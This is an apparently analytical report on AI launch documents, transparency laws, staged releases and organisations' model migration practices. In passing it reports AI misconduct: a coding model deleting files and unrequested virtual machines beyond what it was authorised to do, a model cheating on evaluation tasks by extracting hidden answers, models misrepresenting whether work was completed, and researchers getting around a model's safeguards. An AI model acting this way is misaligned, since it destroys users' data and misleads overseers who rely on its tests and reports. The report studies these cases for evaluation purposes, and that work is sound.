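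However, longer launch documents aren't necessarily more useful to adopters. The first 90 pages of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) are mostly about weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. The next section, on cheating and overreach, is closer to what an office would worry about.

A system card published on launch day can still contain mistakes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 is dated 9 June, the day of the launch. Two days later, Anthropic corrected the model's name on several charts and the effort setting behind a benchmark result. In *Is Claude Mythos the most dishonest*, a reader of the earlier card for Claude Mythos Preview suspects a labelling error in a chart that seems to show the model hallucinating the most, because the surrounding text suggests the opposite. The reader reports that Claude Opus 4.6 flagged the same chart when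 asked to look for problems. Swapped labels on such a chart could lead an adopter to choose the worse model.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) compared 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each.

Some of that drop comes from changes to the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, reports that the researchers set stricter criteria for several indicators and scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney. Without those two, the average would be about 45, so adding them explains only part of the drop.

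The index also covers training data and computing power, so a company could score well without telling a lawyer much about invented citations. But companies disclosed particularly little about how people use their models after release and the effects of that use, which later adopters would want to know. The nonprofit Partnership on AI tracks this kind of reporting. Its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) finds uneven progress among 13 organisations and warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private disclosure.

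### What the law requires at launch

Three laws now bear on launch documents, but none of them requires a developer to publish how often its model gets ordinary work wrong.

| Law | Status | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Public report at or before release, and a public safety framework from the largest developers |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Public safety framework, and incident reports to the state within 72 hours |
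| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties since 2 August 2025, with enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 | Documentation for regulators and downstream developers, and a public summary of training data |

SB 53, which covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, comes closest to requiring a system card. Developers must publish basic facts about such a model by the time they release it, including its intended uses, restrictions, supported languages and release date. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

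The law defines catastrophic risk by thresholds such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model that invented a citation in every tenth legal brief would fall far below these thresholds. Its developer could fully comply with the law without mentioning the problem, although other laws against misleading customers would still apply.

A delay like the one with Gemini 2.5 Pro would be riskier for a developer now, because SB 53 requires the report by the time of release. Access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model doesn't count as a release, so a developer might argue that an "experimental" launch is exempt. That argument would be weak if millions of people could use the model for ordinary work.

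The RAISE Act is also mainly about severe harm, and doesn't yet apply to any launch. The EU's rules come closer to covering everyday reliability, because they require developers to give companies that build the model into their own products enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. A firm that makes legal software could ask the model's developer for this documentation, but a law firm that only uses the finished software has no such right.

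The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act. Its transparency chapter includes a standard form for model documentation. Signatories must supply this information to regulators and downstream developers but are only encouraged to consider publishing it. The safety chapter applies to the most capable models and covers systemic risks such as large-scale cyberattacks. Anthropic treats both SB 53 and the Code as applicable to its models, and its framework for complying with them covers severe risks.

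These priorities are reasonable for lawmakers, because an accountant can at least check a spreadsheet, but the public can't protect itself from a biological weapon by testing a model on its own files. However, they leave everyday reliability dependent on developers' goodwill and customers' bargaining power, and a large bank has far more bargaining power than a five-person accounting practice.

### Do documents change what people do?

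People respond to a stated accuracy figure. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) had participants predict whether people on speed dates would want to meet again. Participants made their own prediction, saw a model's and could then change their answer. The researchers varied the model's claimed accuracy and the accuracy participants observed. Both affected how often people switched to the model's prediction and how much they said they trusted it. The effect of the claimed accuracy also depended on the observed accuracy.

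Adopters have seen hardly any results in the first days after a launch, so a published figure should have unusual influence. In the experiment, the claim and the experience were about the same task. A system card's scores come from the developer's tasks, but people may give them the same weight.

How much weight a published failure rate deserves depends on how similar the developer's test tasks are to the adopter's own. Suppose a model card gives a failure rate of 5%, and an adopter then sees six failures in 60 of her own tasks. If she gives the published rate as much weight as 100 of her own tasks, her combined estimate is (5 + 6)/160, or 6.9%. If the developer's tests seem so different from her work that she gives the rate the weight of only ten tasks, the estimate is (0.5 + 6)/70, or 9.3%. She can't choose between these weights unless the card describes the test tasks in some detail.

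Documents may also affect whether people use a model. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Developers filled in the sections on training most consistently, while those on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact were among the least often completed. The researchers then wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor ones or none, and found that adding the cards was moderately associated with higher weekly downloads.

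Download counts don't show whether users chose the right tasks for a model or noticed its mistakes. Suppose a better model card attracts 20% more users, who rely on the model exactly as earlier users did. The number of wrong answers accepted then also rises by 20%. The extra users may still benefit overall, but the card has increased adoption without improving anyone's calibration. It would improve calibration if some readers learned from it to avoid the model's weak tasks.

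Newer evidence suggests that warnings can work when people see them next to an answer. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people medical questions, some with answers from a fictional search engine based on a language model. When the answers expressed uncertainty in the first person, participants agreed with the system less and answered more accurately, apparently because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers. Impersonal wording had a weaker effect that wasn't statistically significant. This fits Steyvers and colleagues' finding that people are better at judging answers when the wording matches the model's internal confidence.

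Each of those warnings was about a single answer, which makes them easier to act on than a general statement that a model sometimes hallucinates. No experiment seems to have given professionals a frontier model's system card and then measured which of the model's outputs they accepted, so any claim that longer cards lead to better-calibrated trust is still a guess.

### A one-page summary for adopters

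A document meant to improve reliance would start from the decisions adopters make, such as which tasks to hand over and which outputs to check. It could fit on one page. Apart from the GPT-6.2 Astra figures, the entries below are invented:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Version and set-up | Model 5.3, medium effort, in the developer's own coding tool |
| Known failures, with rates | Leaves a known obstacle out of its final report in 22% of coding tests where it meets one; previous version 11% |
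| Factual questions | 61% right, 14% wrong, 25% no answer |
| Variation between runs | Of 200 tasks run five times each, 140 always succeeded, 20 always failed, 40 varied |
| Got worse since the last version | Stops before the work is done more often in jobs over two hours |
| Untested uses | Tax returns, scanned handwriting, contracts in Polish |
| Next revision | Four weeks after release, or sooner if the model or its safeguards change |

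Readers need to know the sample size behind each rate. Three failures in 20 tests and 150 in 1,000 are both 15%, but the first is consistent with a true rate from 3% to 38% and the second only with about 13% to 17%. Readers also need to know what situation each rate describes. Astra's 22% applies only when the model runs into an obstacle, so a manager who read it as a failure rate for all coding work would be far too pessimistic.

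A list of untested uses may be the most helpful entry in a launch document and the hardest to write, since nobody can list everything a general-purpose model might do. A developer could still name the common professional uses it did not test. Readers can easily overlook a missing test, but an accountant who reads "we did not test tax returns" has a reason to try the model on a few old returns first.

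The revision date matters because within a month the developer would have complaints, logs of interrupted tasks and perhaps its first serious incidents. If the developer committed to a date in advance, it would find it harder to leave bad news out, and adopters could tell from a missed date that the page was stale.

Even dedicated readers struggle with current launch documents. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, part of a regular series of system card reviews, acknowledges skipping parts of a 319-page card. At two minutes a page, reading all of it would take more than ten hours, and the next model may be out within weeks. A single-page document would be short enough to read, but most people who open a chat application would still ignore it, just as many Claude Code users seem to have approved permission requests out of habit.

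The summary can be useful even if few people read it. The engineer who switches a product to a new model decides for all of its users, and at a law firm it is enough for one partner to learn that memos require more checking than before. Software vendors could also use the entries to show warnings where people work. For example, a spreadsheet tool could warn users who open a file with merged cells that the model is known to handle them poorly.

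A more serious problem is that the developer would be writing about its own product. It could list harmless failures and choose easy tests, and readers might take a short list to mean the model has no other faults. Companies that published honest rates could also look worse than rivals that published none. Independent testers could reduce these problems by choosing some of the tests or rerunning a sample of them.

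Customers could check some of the numbers too. If the page gives a failure rate of 2% for spreadsheets and an accountant finds four failures in her first 20, the probability of seeing at least that many by chance is less than one in 1,000, assuming failures are independent. Either the published rate is wrong or her spreadsheets are much harder than the ones in the test, and either way she has good reason to keep checking them.

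## Do staged releases give evidence time to arrive?

A warning in a launch document helps only people who read it before they rely on the model. A developer can also slow adoption directly with a staged release, opening the model to successively larger groups. Several frontier models came out this way in 2026. The early stages produced a lot of evidence about hacking and safeguards, but very little about how often the models get ordinary work wrong.

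### How a staged release works

The developer usually starts with its own staff, then adds outside testers and chosen customers, and finally lets in everyone else. At each stage it can read logs, collect complaints and compare the new model's results with the old one's before deciding whether to continue. If the results aren't good enough, it can send everyone's requests back to the previous model, as OpenAI did with its sycophantic GPT-4o update.

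A small first stage limits the damage a fault does before the developer can fix it. Suppose a model deletes important files in one of every 100,000 sessions, and the developer notices after ten reports, then takes three days to respond. With 10 million sessions a day, about 310 users would lose files. If the developer had released the model to only 1% of users, about 13 would lose files.

Evidence about a model comes from people using it, so a release to few users produces it slowly. If a full release would produce ten reports in a few hours, a release to 1% of users would take ten days to produce them. A stage in which nobody uses the model for ordinary work could last for months and still give adopters no useful evidence.

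OpenAI made the method well known in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model that it feared people would use for spam and fake news. It published the smallest of four versions in February and the largest in November. Anyone could download GPT-2, so OpenAI could not have withdrawn a version after releasing it, and it staged the release by model size instead of by user group. By November, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It had also learned that people found GPT-2's text convincing and that such text was hard to detect. There was little discussion of whether GPT-2 was reliable enough for work, because few people would have used it that way.

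### Nine weeks of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but restricted access because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to a group of launch partners and over 40 other organisations so they could secure their software, and promised to share what it learned. By 22 May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations could join if they met the entry requirements. A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with much stronger safeguards, to the public.

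The restricted stage produced evidence. Anthropic reported that finding flaws had become so fast that checking and patching them was now the bottleneck. Early users told Axios that the results still depended on skilled people directing the model (*Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute also tested the model and reported a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*).

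The most thorough outside review of the public evidence came out on 11 June, two days after Fable 5's release. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a flaw from writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. Epoch combined about 15 benchmarks, mostly of exploit writing, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval of three to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

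Some sceptics argued that the two models were about equally good. Epoch found that these sceptics had often relied on tests of an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, or on benchmarks where both models scored near the maximum. The version that Glasswing partners used was clearly better at writing exploits.

The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear. Across 21 organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so partners were also searching much harder. The May figure is 3.6 times the baseline. If partners had tripled their searching and flaws found rose in proportion, the model would account for an improvement of only about 20%.

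Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, which is widely used and heavily audited software, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found more than earlier tools had. Epoch concludes that older models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview is probably better at avoiding false alarms and identifying which flaws matter.

The security expert Bruce Schneier is harsher in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026). He calls the project "a fantastic PR move", rejects the claim that the model finds flaws better than others do, and complains that Anthropic withheld the details needed to check its figures. His scepticism fits Epoch's findings on discovery better than those on exploits, but he is right that a restricted stage makes a developer's claims harder to check. To settle whether the model is better at finding flaws,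 some partners would have had to search similar code with an older model and the same budget.

Anthropic used the months before Fable 5's release to strengthen its safeguards, and doubled the staff working on them in the final month. Its own teams, the US government, the AI Security Institute and private organisations spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the safeguards. None of this would help an accountant decide whether to use Fable 5, because the partners were doing security work. The most detailed evidence on everyday failures, the 886 sessions in the June system card, came from Anthropic's own staff.

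### GPT-5.6 and the twenty companies

On 26 June, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the US government's request. The government was mainly concerned about the model's hacking ability. Fortune (2026) reports that an executive order signed that month told agencies to set up a voluntary process for developers to give the government up to 30 days of early access to powerful models. That process didn't exist yet, so OpenAI and the government improvised one.

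Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the first group was around 20 companies and that the government had approved their participation. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says only that OpenAI had shared the companies' names with the government. OpenAI had been showing the government its plans for about a month but hadn't anticipated such tight limits. It expected to add more companies the following week.

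OpenAI agreed to the restriction but argued that it shouldn't become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from customers, foreign partners and people who defend computer systems. Sam Altman had made the same point to employees in a memo quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI has a commercial interest in opening access to its models quickly, but its objection about defenders is still reasonable, since they can't use a model to patch their systems until they have it.

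The preview lasted 13 days. OpenAI had said it wanted to learn whether legitimate users could "still complete normal work reliably and efficiently". In context, this meant how often the safeguards would block or delay harmless requests, rather than how reliable the models were in everyday use. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the post for the general release on 9 July, says that partners had helped to test and strengthen the safeguards. The released version of Sol, the strongest model in the family, blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged that this could interfere with harmless work.

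The post also quotes customers who had tested the model, including the app-building service Lovable, which reported that 15% fewer runs got stuck than with the previous model. If 10% of runs used to get stuck, that would be a fall to 8.5%, and detecting it reliably would take about 5,800 runs per model. Unlike an individual, a service that builds apps for many customers can collect that many quickly. Early customers could therefore supply good evidence on reliability within days, but OpenAI published the result as a testimonial, without the number of runs or the kinds of project.

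### The deleted files

Users began reporting that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files a few days after the general release. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in an international register of AI incidents, is dated 12 July. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) describes separate reports from three developers, one of whom said the damage began after the model had finished the task. Matt Shumer, who had tested Sol before the release and called it amazing, said it had deleted almost everything on his Mac.

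OpenAI had found related behaviour before the preview began. The *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes an internal case in which an employee authorised the model to delete three virtual machines. The model couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the work running on them and deleted working copies of code. OpenAI advises people to supervise the model when it works as a coding agent, especially on long jobs. The card also reports that Sol scored slightly below GPT-5.5 on a test of avoiding accidental overwriting of users' data.

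OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published with the general release, discusses that test in the same words. Its summary adds one point, about the stricter cyber safeguards. Over the 13 days, OpenAI updated what it told readers about misuse but not about lost data.

On 16 July, Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's explanation of what it called a handful of reports of deleted files. OpenAI said the deletions were most common when users had given the coding agent full access to their computer, without a sandbox to limit which files it could touch. The model would try to change the home folder setting to point to a temporary folder, then delete the user's actual home folder by mistake. This doesn't explain the reports of deleted databases.

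The preview could easily have missed this fault. Companies that the government approves for early access probably have careful security teams, who would use a sandbox. Suppose the deletion happens once in every 100,000 sessions run without a sandbox. If the preview companies ran 200,000 sessions but only 5% of them lacked a sandbox, they had about a 10% chance of seeing at least one deletion. After the general release, two million sessions without a sandbox would produce about 20.

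The preview put the system card online 13 days before most people could use the model, far more reading time than most launches allow. But the card's warning that the model tended to take actions nobody had asked for seems to have received little attention. The day before the release, Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026) covered early testers' praise for the model's speed, creativity, mathematics and Pokémon playing, but did not mention this tendency.

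### When more time wouldn't help

Waiting produces evidence only if someone has a test that works. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before the preview, and the model cheated on its software tasks more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) therefore got very different estimates of the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, depending on how it treated the cheating:

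| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these measurements robust. Another month with the same tasks wouldn't have fixed the problem, because METR needed tasks that were longer and harder to cheat on. The cheating was still useful evidence for adopters, because it shows that programmers should check how Sol's code passed its tests before accepting it.

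Developers can gather some evidence on reliability without a public stage. OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, had Sol rewrite the final answer in each, and used an automated system to label the results. From this it predicted that Sol would misrepresent whether it had completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. But in a similar simulation of coding work inside OpenAI, Sol took seriously objectionable actions, such as deleting cloud data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5.

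These simulations are approximate. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5, the predicted rates of misbehaviour in ChatGPT differed from the real ones by a median factor of 1.5. Replaying old conversations also can't show what people will ask for once they believe a new model can do more. But simulations are an inexpensive way to get failure rates on realistic work before release, and a developer could run them on tax returns or contracts as easily as on chats if it has permission to use the data.

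Limited access can also give outside testers a head start on the public. Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on its index on 28 October, when only selected users could try it. Carbon's higher hallucination rate was also public by then, so adopters could learn about both before they could rely on the model. This is an advantage over a launch where benchmark results arrive after the first rush of use. But the evidence came from an outside test with fixed tasks, not from any known reports by the selected users.

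### Why the Fable 5 suspension wasn't an evaluation

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 four days after its public release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June and barred access by foreign nationals, wherever they were. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

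Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the export controls to a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic disputes that this was dangerous, because every model it tested could write the same code, including its small Haiku 4.5. It still trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. CAISI, a US government testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes the fix for the 18-day standoff as a single safety filter.

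Those 18 days of testing examined a method of misuse. Evidence on reliability comes from people giving the model work and checking the results, and the suspension stopped nearly all of that. Suppose a user had given Fable 12 tasks on each of the four working days and found no failures. On 12 June, those 48 tasks would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 6%, and the user could not have narrowed that range by 1 July, when access returned.

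Users could still have learned something from the suspension. A mistake in code written on 10 June might have surfaced at the end of the month. People who had to return to an older model could also have found out how much they missed Fable, if at all. There seem to be no published findings on either. Vercel recorded the suspension but didn't trace where Fable's users went. OpenAI's share of spending on the gateway rose from 13.3% in May to 16.1% in June, but there is no evidence that the suspension caused this.

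Fable was slightly different when it returned. Anthropic warned that the new filter would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and that Claude Opus 4.8 would answer blocked requests. A programmer who had formed her opinion of Fable in June might therefore have found it more frustrating in July. The three weeks since launch did not amount to a track record, because the model had been offline for most of them and had returned with different safeguards.

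### What waiting costs

Each stage delays the benefits for everyone outside it. Cawley's six-week "half-life" for models in Vercel's data suggests that three weeks of staging could take up much of a model's busiest period. The delay doesn't affect a hospital that would have taken months to approve the model anyway, but it could seriously hurt a security team facing attackers who already have a similar model.

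Restricted access is also unequal. The first 20 companies could build products on GPT-5.6 while their competitors waited, and a small firm in Brazil had little chance of being among them. The government's restriction also cut off people who were already testing the model. The company Every lost its access at the end of June, and Theo Browne told his followers that he "quickly started to go insane" without Sol. In these cases, the preview reduced independent testing.

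Scarcity may also raise expectations. Before GPT-5.6's general release, one early tester called it the best model he had ever used, and few others could test that claim. Axios noted that many of the most enthusiastic reviews came from OpenAI employees. With Mythos Preview, restricted access seems to have magnified fear as well as admiration. Governments rushed to assess the danger, but Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported on 20 May that the early fears looked exaggerated. No study seems to have separated the effect of scarcity from the excitement that models released to everyone at once also attract.

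The evidence from one stage may not apply to the next, either. On 6 August, four weeks after the general release, OpenAI put updated versions of GPT-5.6 into ChatGPT but kept the July versions in its coding tool. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the update, distinguishes the versions by month. A ChatGPT user who had read about the July version of Sol could not assume that the updated Sol performed the same way.

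### A staged release that measures reliability

A developer could use a staged release to answer adopters' questions by choosing early users at random from a waiting list. Applicants would state their profession and how they use AI. The early users would then resemble the people on the list, instead of being mostly experts, partners and fans. Applicants who weren't chosen would keep using the old model, so the developer could compare how often similar work goes wrong with each model.

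The developer should compare how often people in each group redo work, correct serious errors or abandon a task. Ratings alone would be a poor measure, as the GPT-4o update showed. The groups should be everyone who was offered the new model and everyone who wasn't, because the people who choose to use it are likely to be the most enthusiastic. But if only half of those offered the model use it, the difference between the groups halves, and the study needs four times as many people to detect it.

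Colleagues share files and advice, so it would often be better to select whole organisations than individuals. That reduces the effective sample size, for the same reason that 60 tasks from six projects provide less evidence than 60 unrelated tasks.

Before the first stage, the developer would publish the results that would allow it to let more people in. For a serious failure such as deleting files without permission, the rule of three gives a simple criterion. If each user runs three sessions a day for five days, and no serious failure occurs, each stage would rule out these rates with 95% confidence:

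| Stage | Users | Sessions in a week | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 3 | 200,000 | 3 million | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Because each stage is ten times larger than the last, it can check for failures that are ten times rarer in the same amount of time. If one serious failure occurred in the first stage, the developer would need a total of about 47,000 sessions with no other serious failure to support the same limit on the failure rate, which would take roughly three more working days. The developer would have to set the number of extensions in advance, because otherwise it could keep extending the stage until a bad model passed by chance.

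At the hypothetical rate from the GPT-5.6 example, one deletion per 100,000 sessions without a sandbox, this design would probably have caught the fault before the general release. If 30% of randomly chosen users worked without a sandbox, the second stage would have had about a 60% chance of producing at least one deletion, and the third would have produced about nine. These figures assume that sessions are independent and that users notice and report every failure. Deleted files are hard to miss, but users could miss an invented citation in all three stages, so someone would also have to check a random sample of the work.

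At the end of each stage, the developer would then publish every serious failure, with the version, settings and number of sessions. An outside body should hold the reports, because a developer that has announced a launch date has a strong reason to decide that a failure doesn't count. Publishing before the next group joins would give that group information that today's adopters usually have to find out for themselves.

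If a model could help people attack computer systems, choosing its users at random from the public would be reckless, but a developer could still choose at random among vetted applicants. If Anthropic had more qualified applicants for Glasswing than places, it could have admitted a random half of them in June and given the rest an older model with the same budget. Comparing the flaws each half found would have answered much of the question that Epoch couldn't settle.

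Commercial pressure is a bigger obstacle. The three stages would take at least three weeks, and a developer could lose customers to rivals if it were the only one to wait. The US executive order already allows for up to 30 days of early access before a wider release, so a delay of this length is conceivable, but that time is for the government to examine dangerous capabilities. If the government allowed it, a developer could avoid most of the delay by running the first stage, in which 2,000 people do their ordinary work, during those 30 days.

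## How can an organisation adopt a new model before the evidence is complete?

Thorough outside reviews of a new model can take months, while models in Vercel's data had a half-life of about six weeks. An organisation that waits for complete evidence may therefore never adopt a new model.

An organisation can stay on its old model only until the provider retires it. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) cites estimates that commercial models now last 6 to 12 months, down from 18 to 24. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. OpenAI promises six months for most models but as little as two weeks for previews. Kim searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for changes that moved software off retired models, and estimates that 82% came after the shutdown date. Many of these programs hadn't visibly broken, but their owners could no longer compare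 the old model with its replacement.

Organisations therefore have to decide which tasks to give a new model now, and with what checks.

### Delay against failure

Suppose a new model saves *g* per task compared with the current way of working, and each failure costs *L*. If it fails with probability *p*, adopting it saves more than it loses on average when *g* is greater than *pL*, that is, when *p* is below *g*/*L*.

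Now suppose the organisation has checked 60 tasks of each kind below and found no failures. By the rule of three, a failure rate of up to 5% is still plausible. The amounts are invented:

| Task | Saving per task | Cost of a failure | Expected loss at 5% | Break-even failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting memos that a lawyer reads in full | $10 | $30 | $1.50 | 33% |
| Unattended changes to a live payment system | $50 | $20,000 | $1,000 | 0.25% |
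| The same changes, with automatic reversal within minutes | $50 | $500 | $25 | 10% |

The firm should start drafting memos with the new model now. Even at a 5% failure rate, the firm gains $8.50 per memo, so a team that writes 200 memos a month would lose $1,700 for each month it waits. For unattended changes to the payment system, the expected loss is 20 times the saving, so waiting is much cheaper.

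The third row has the same model and the same evidence as the second, but the organisation has reduced the damage that failures do, which it can often do faster than it can collect more evidence. However, automatic reversal only helps with failures that are detected, so a change that corrupts records unnoticed for a month belongs in the second row. Averages are also a poor guide when one failure could bankrupt the firm.

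### How GitLab changes models

GitLab, a company that sells a platform for building software, publishes its internal procedure for moving AI features to a new model. GitLab's *Model Migration Process* has these main steps:

1. A central AI team opens a tracking issue, adds the new model to the company's gateway and checks that the infrastructure supports it.
2. The team that owns each feature adjusts its prompts if necessary and evaluates the new model on that feature.
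3. The feature team puts the model behind a feature flag, a switch that controls which users get it, and turns it on for a small percentage of them.
4. The team monitors performance and gradually raises the percentage. If problems appear, it turns the flag off and users go back to the old model.
5. Once the new model is stable, the team removes the flag and updates the documentation. If the provider is retiring the old model, GitLab also removes the remaining references to it.

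A simple model update, such as Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 3.7, usually takes one to two weeks. A new provider or a major version change takes one to two months. GitLab aims to finish replacing a retiring model at least two to four weeks before the provider's cutoff. With 60 days' notice, that leaves 32 to 46 days for the work, which may be too short for a complex migration.

It makes sense for the feature teams to run the evaluations, because they know what a good result looks like. But the guide doesn't specify how large the first group should be, how long to watch it or what results would justify adding more users, so a team under pressure could declare almost any model stable. GitLab also warns that it may change models with no notice to customers beyond its documentation, so even when GitLab migrates carefully, customers can be moved to a model they didn't choose.

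### Testing on the organisation's own work

A private test set consists of an organisation's own tasks, kept unpublished so that model developers can't train on them. It can reveal problems that an average benchmark score doesn't show.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 900 benchmark questions, asking each question 50 times. They compared three upgrade paths on three benchmarks. The average score rose in six of the nine comparisons, but in those six, the newer model did reliably worse on between 4.4% and 8.3% of questions. On each of these questions, its success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points, and by more than chance could plausibly explain.

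Asking each question once would have missed most of these declines. When Xu and Wu picked one answer per model at random, the answer changed from right to wrong in only 87 of the 202 reliable declines. Another 88 answers changed from right to wrong on questions with no reliable decline. The rates may be lower for easier work, since Xu and Wu chose benchmarks that were fairly difficult for the models, but there is still a strong case for repeating tests.

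The results also depended on the standard for a correct answer. From GPT-5.5 to Sol, the score for following instructions fell by 3.9 points under strict marking but by only 0.04 points when the marking ignored small differences in format. A person reading the answers might not care about these differences, but software that expects an exact format could stop working.

*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company Verint tested replacements for Claude 3 Haiku, which it used in a service that handles 5.3 million chats a month, mainly for call-centre staff. Verint used the old model as the baseline because its quality was already acceptable. The company tested 11 candidates on public questions and 51 examples of its own, and counted "I don't know" separately from wrong answers because a confident mistake is worse for a customer.

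An AI grader marked the answers, and three people checked a sample of its marks. On Verint's own questions, the grader accepted about 90% of correct answers but 38% of wrong ones. A simple correction divides the difference between two models' pass rates by 0.905 − 0.375, or 0.53. A five-point lead in the grader's marks would then mean a true lead of about nine points, but the correction increases random error by the same factor. Casey and colleagues used a more complex statistical method that also accounts for the small samples.

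They then eliminated models that broke the required format, weren't clearly more accurate than the old one, or responded too slowly. Claude 4.5 Haiku was the most accurate, but it was expensive and unavailable in some regions. Verint chose the cheaper Qwen3-32B as its main model and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for work that involves files. A public ranking couldn't have reflected these constraints.

Grading by hand is slow. Experts who graded professional tasks for OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, without knowing whether a person or a model had done the work, took over an hour per question, according to One Useful Thing. At that rate, grading 30 tasks from each of two models would take more than 60 hours. But an organisation can reuse its tests. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the first migration at the software company Tursio took a couple of months, and that a structured process with a reusable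 set of tests cut this to a couple of weeks.

### Silent trials in medicine

Hospitals sometimes run a new AI system in shadow mode, which means using it on real cases without showing its output to anyone treating the patients. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a shadow-mode evaluation in Britain's National Health Service that followed guidance from the Royal College of Radiologists. Neither radiologists nor other clinicians could see the output, so it couldn't influence care. Researchers reviewed the anonymised results afterwards and used them to choose settings and prepare a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough to use.

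People don't see the model's output during a silent trial, so they can't over-rely on it, but the trial also can't test how they will use it. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that such a trial can assess accuracy, speed and technical failures on incoming cases, but can't directly establish that the system saves pathologists time. Methods also vary, and *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review that found no formal guidance for silent trials in healthcare.

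A law firm could do the same with a general-purpose model. For two weeks, the old and new models would each write every research memo, but lawyers would receive only the old model's version. Someone would compare the pairs afterwards. Running two agents in parallel is harder because both might change the same files, so the new one would need its own copy of the system.

### A small share of traffic and a way back

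After these tests, an organisation can let the new model handle a small share of real requests. For prompt changes, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends starting with 5–10% of traffic and watching it for 24 to 48 hours. Whether that is long enough depends on how many requests the organisation receives. With 1,000 requests a day, 5% of traffic over two days is 100 requests, and even if all succeed, the failure rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. With 100,000 requests a day, the same test without a failure would lower that upper limit to about 0.03%.

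The organisation should keep the model version fixed during the trial. A guide to AI in industrial control, *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026), also recommends logging the model's exact identifier with every decision and replaying recorded faults at every update. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends also rerunning a fixed set of tests after changes to prompts or major updates to the document collection.

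Pinning a model version doesn't guarantee identical behaviour. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a security-related test the next. The paper suggests that an unannounced infrastructure change was the cause, though ordinary variation between runs could also explain a single failure.
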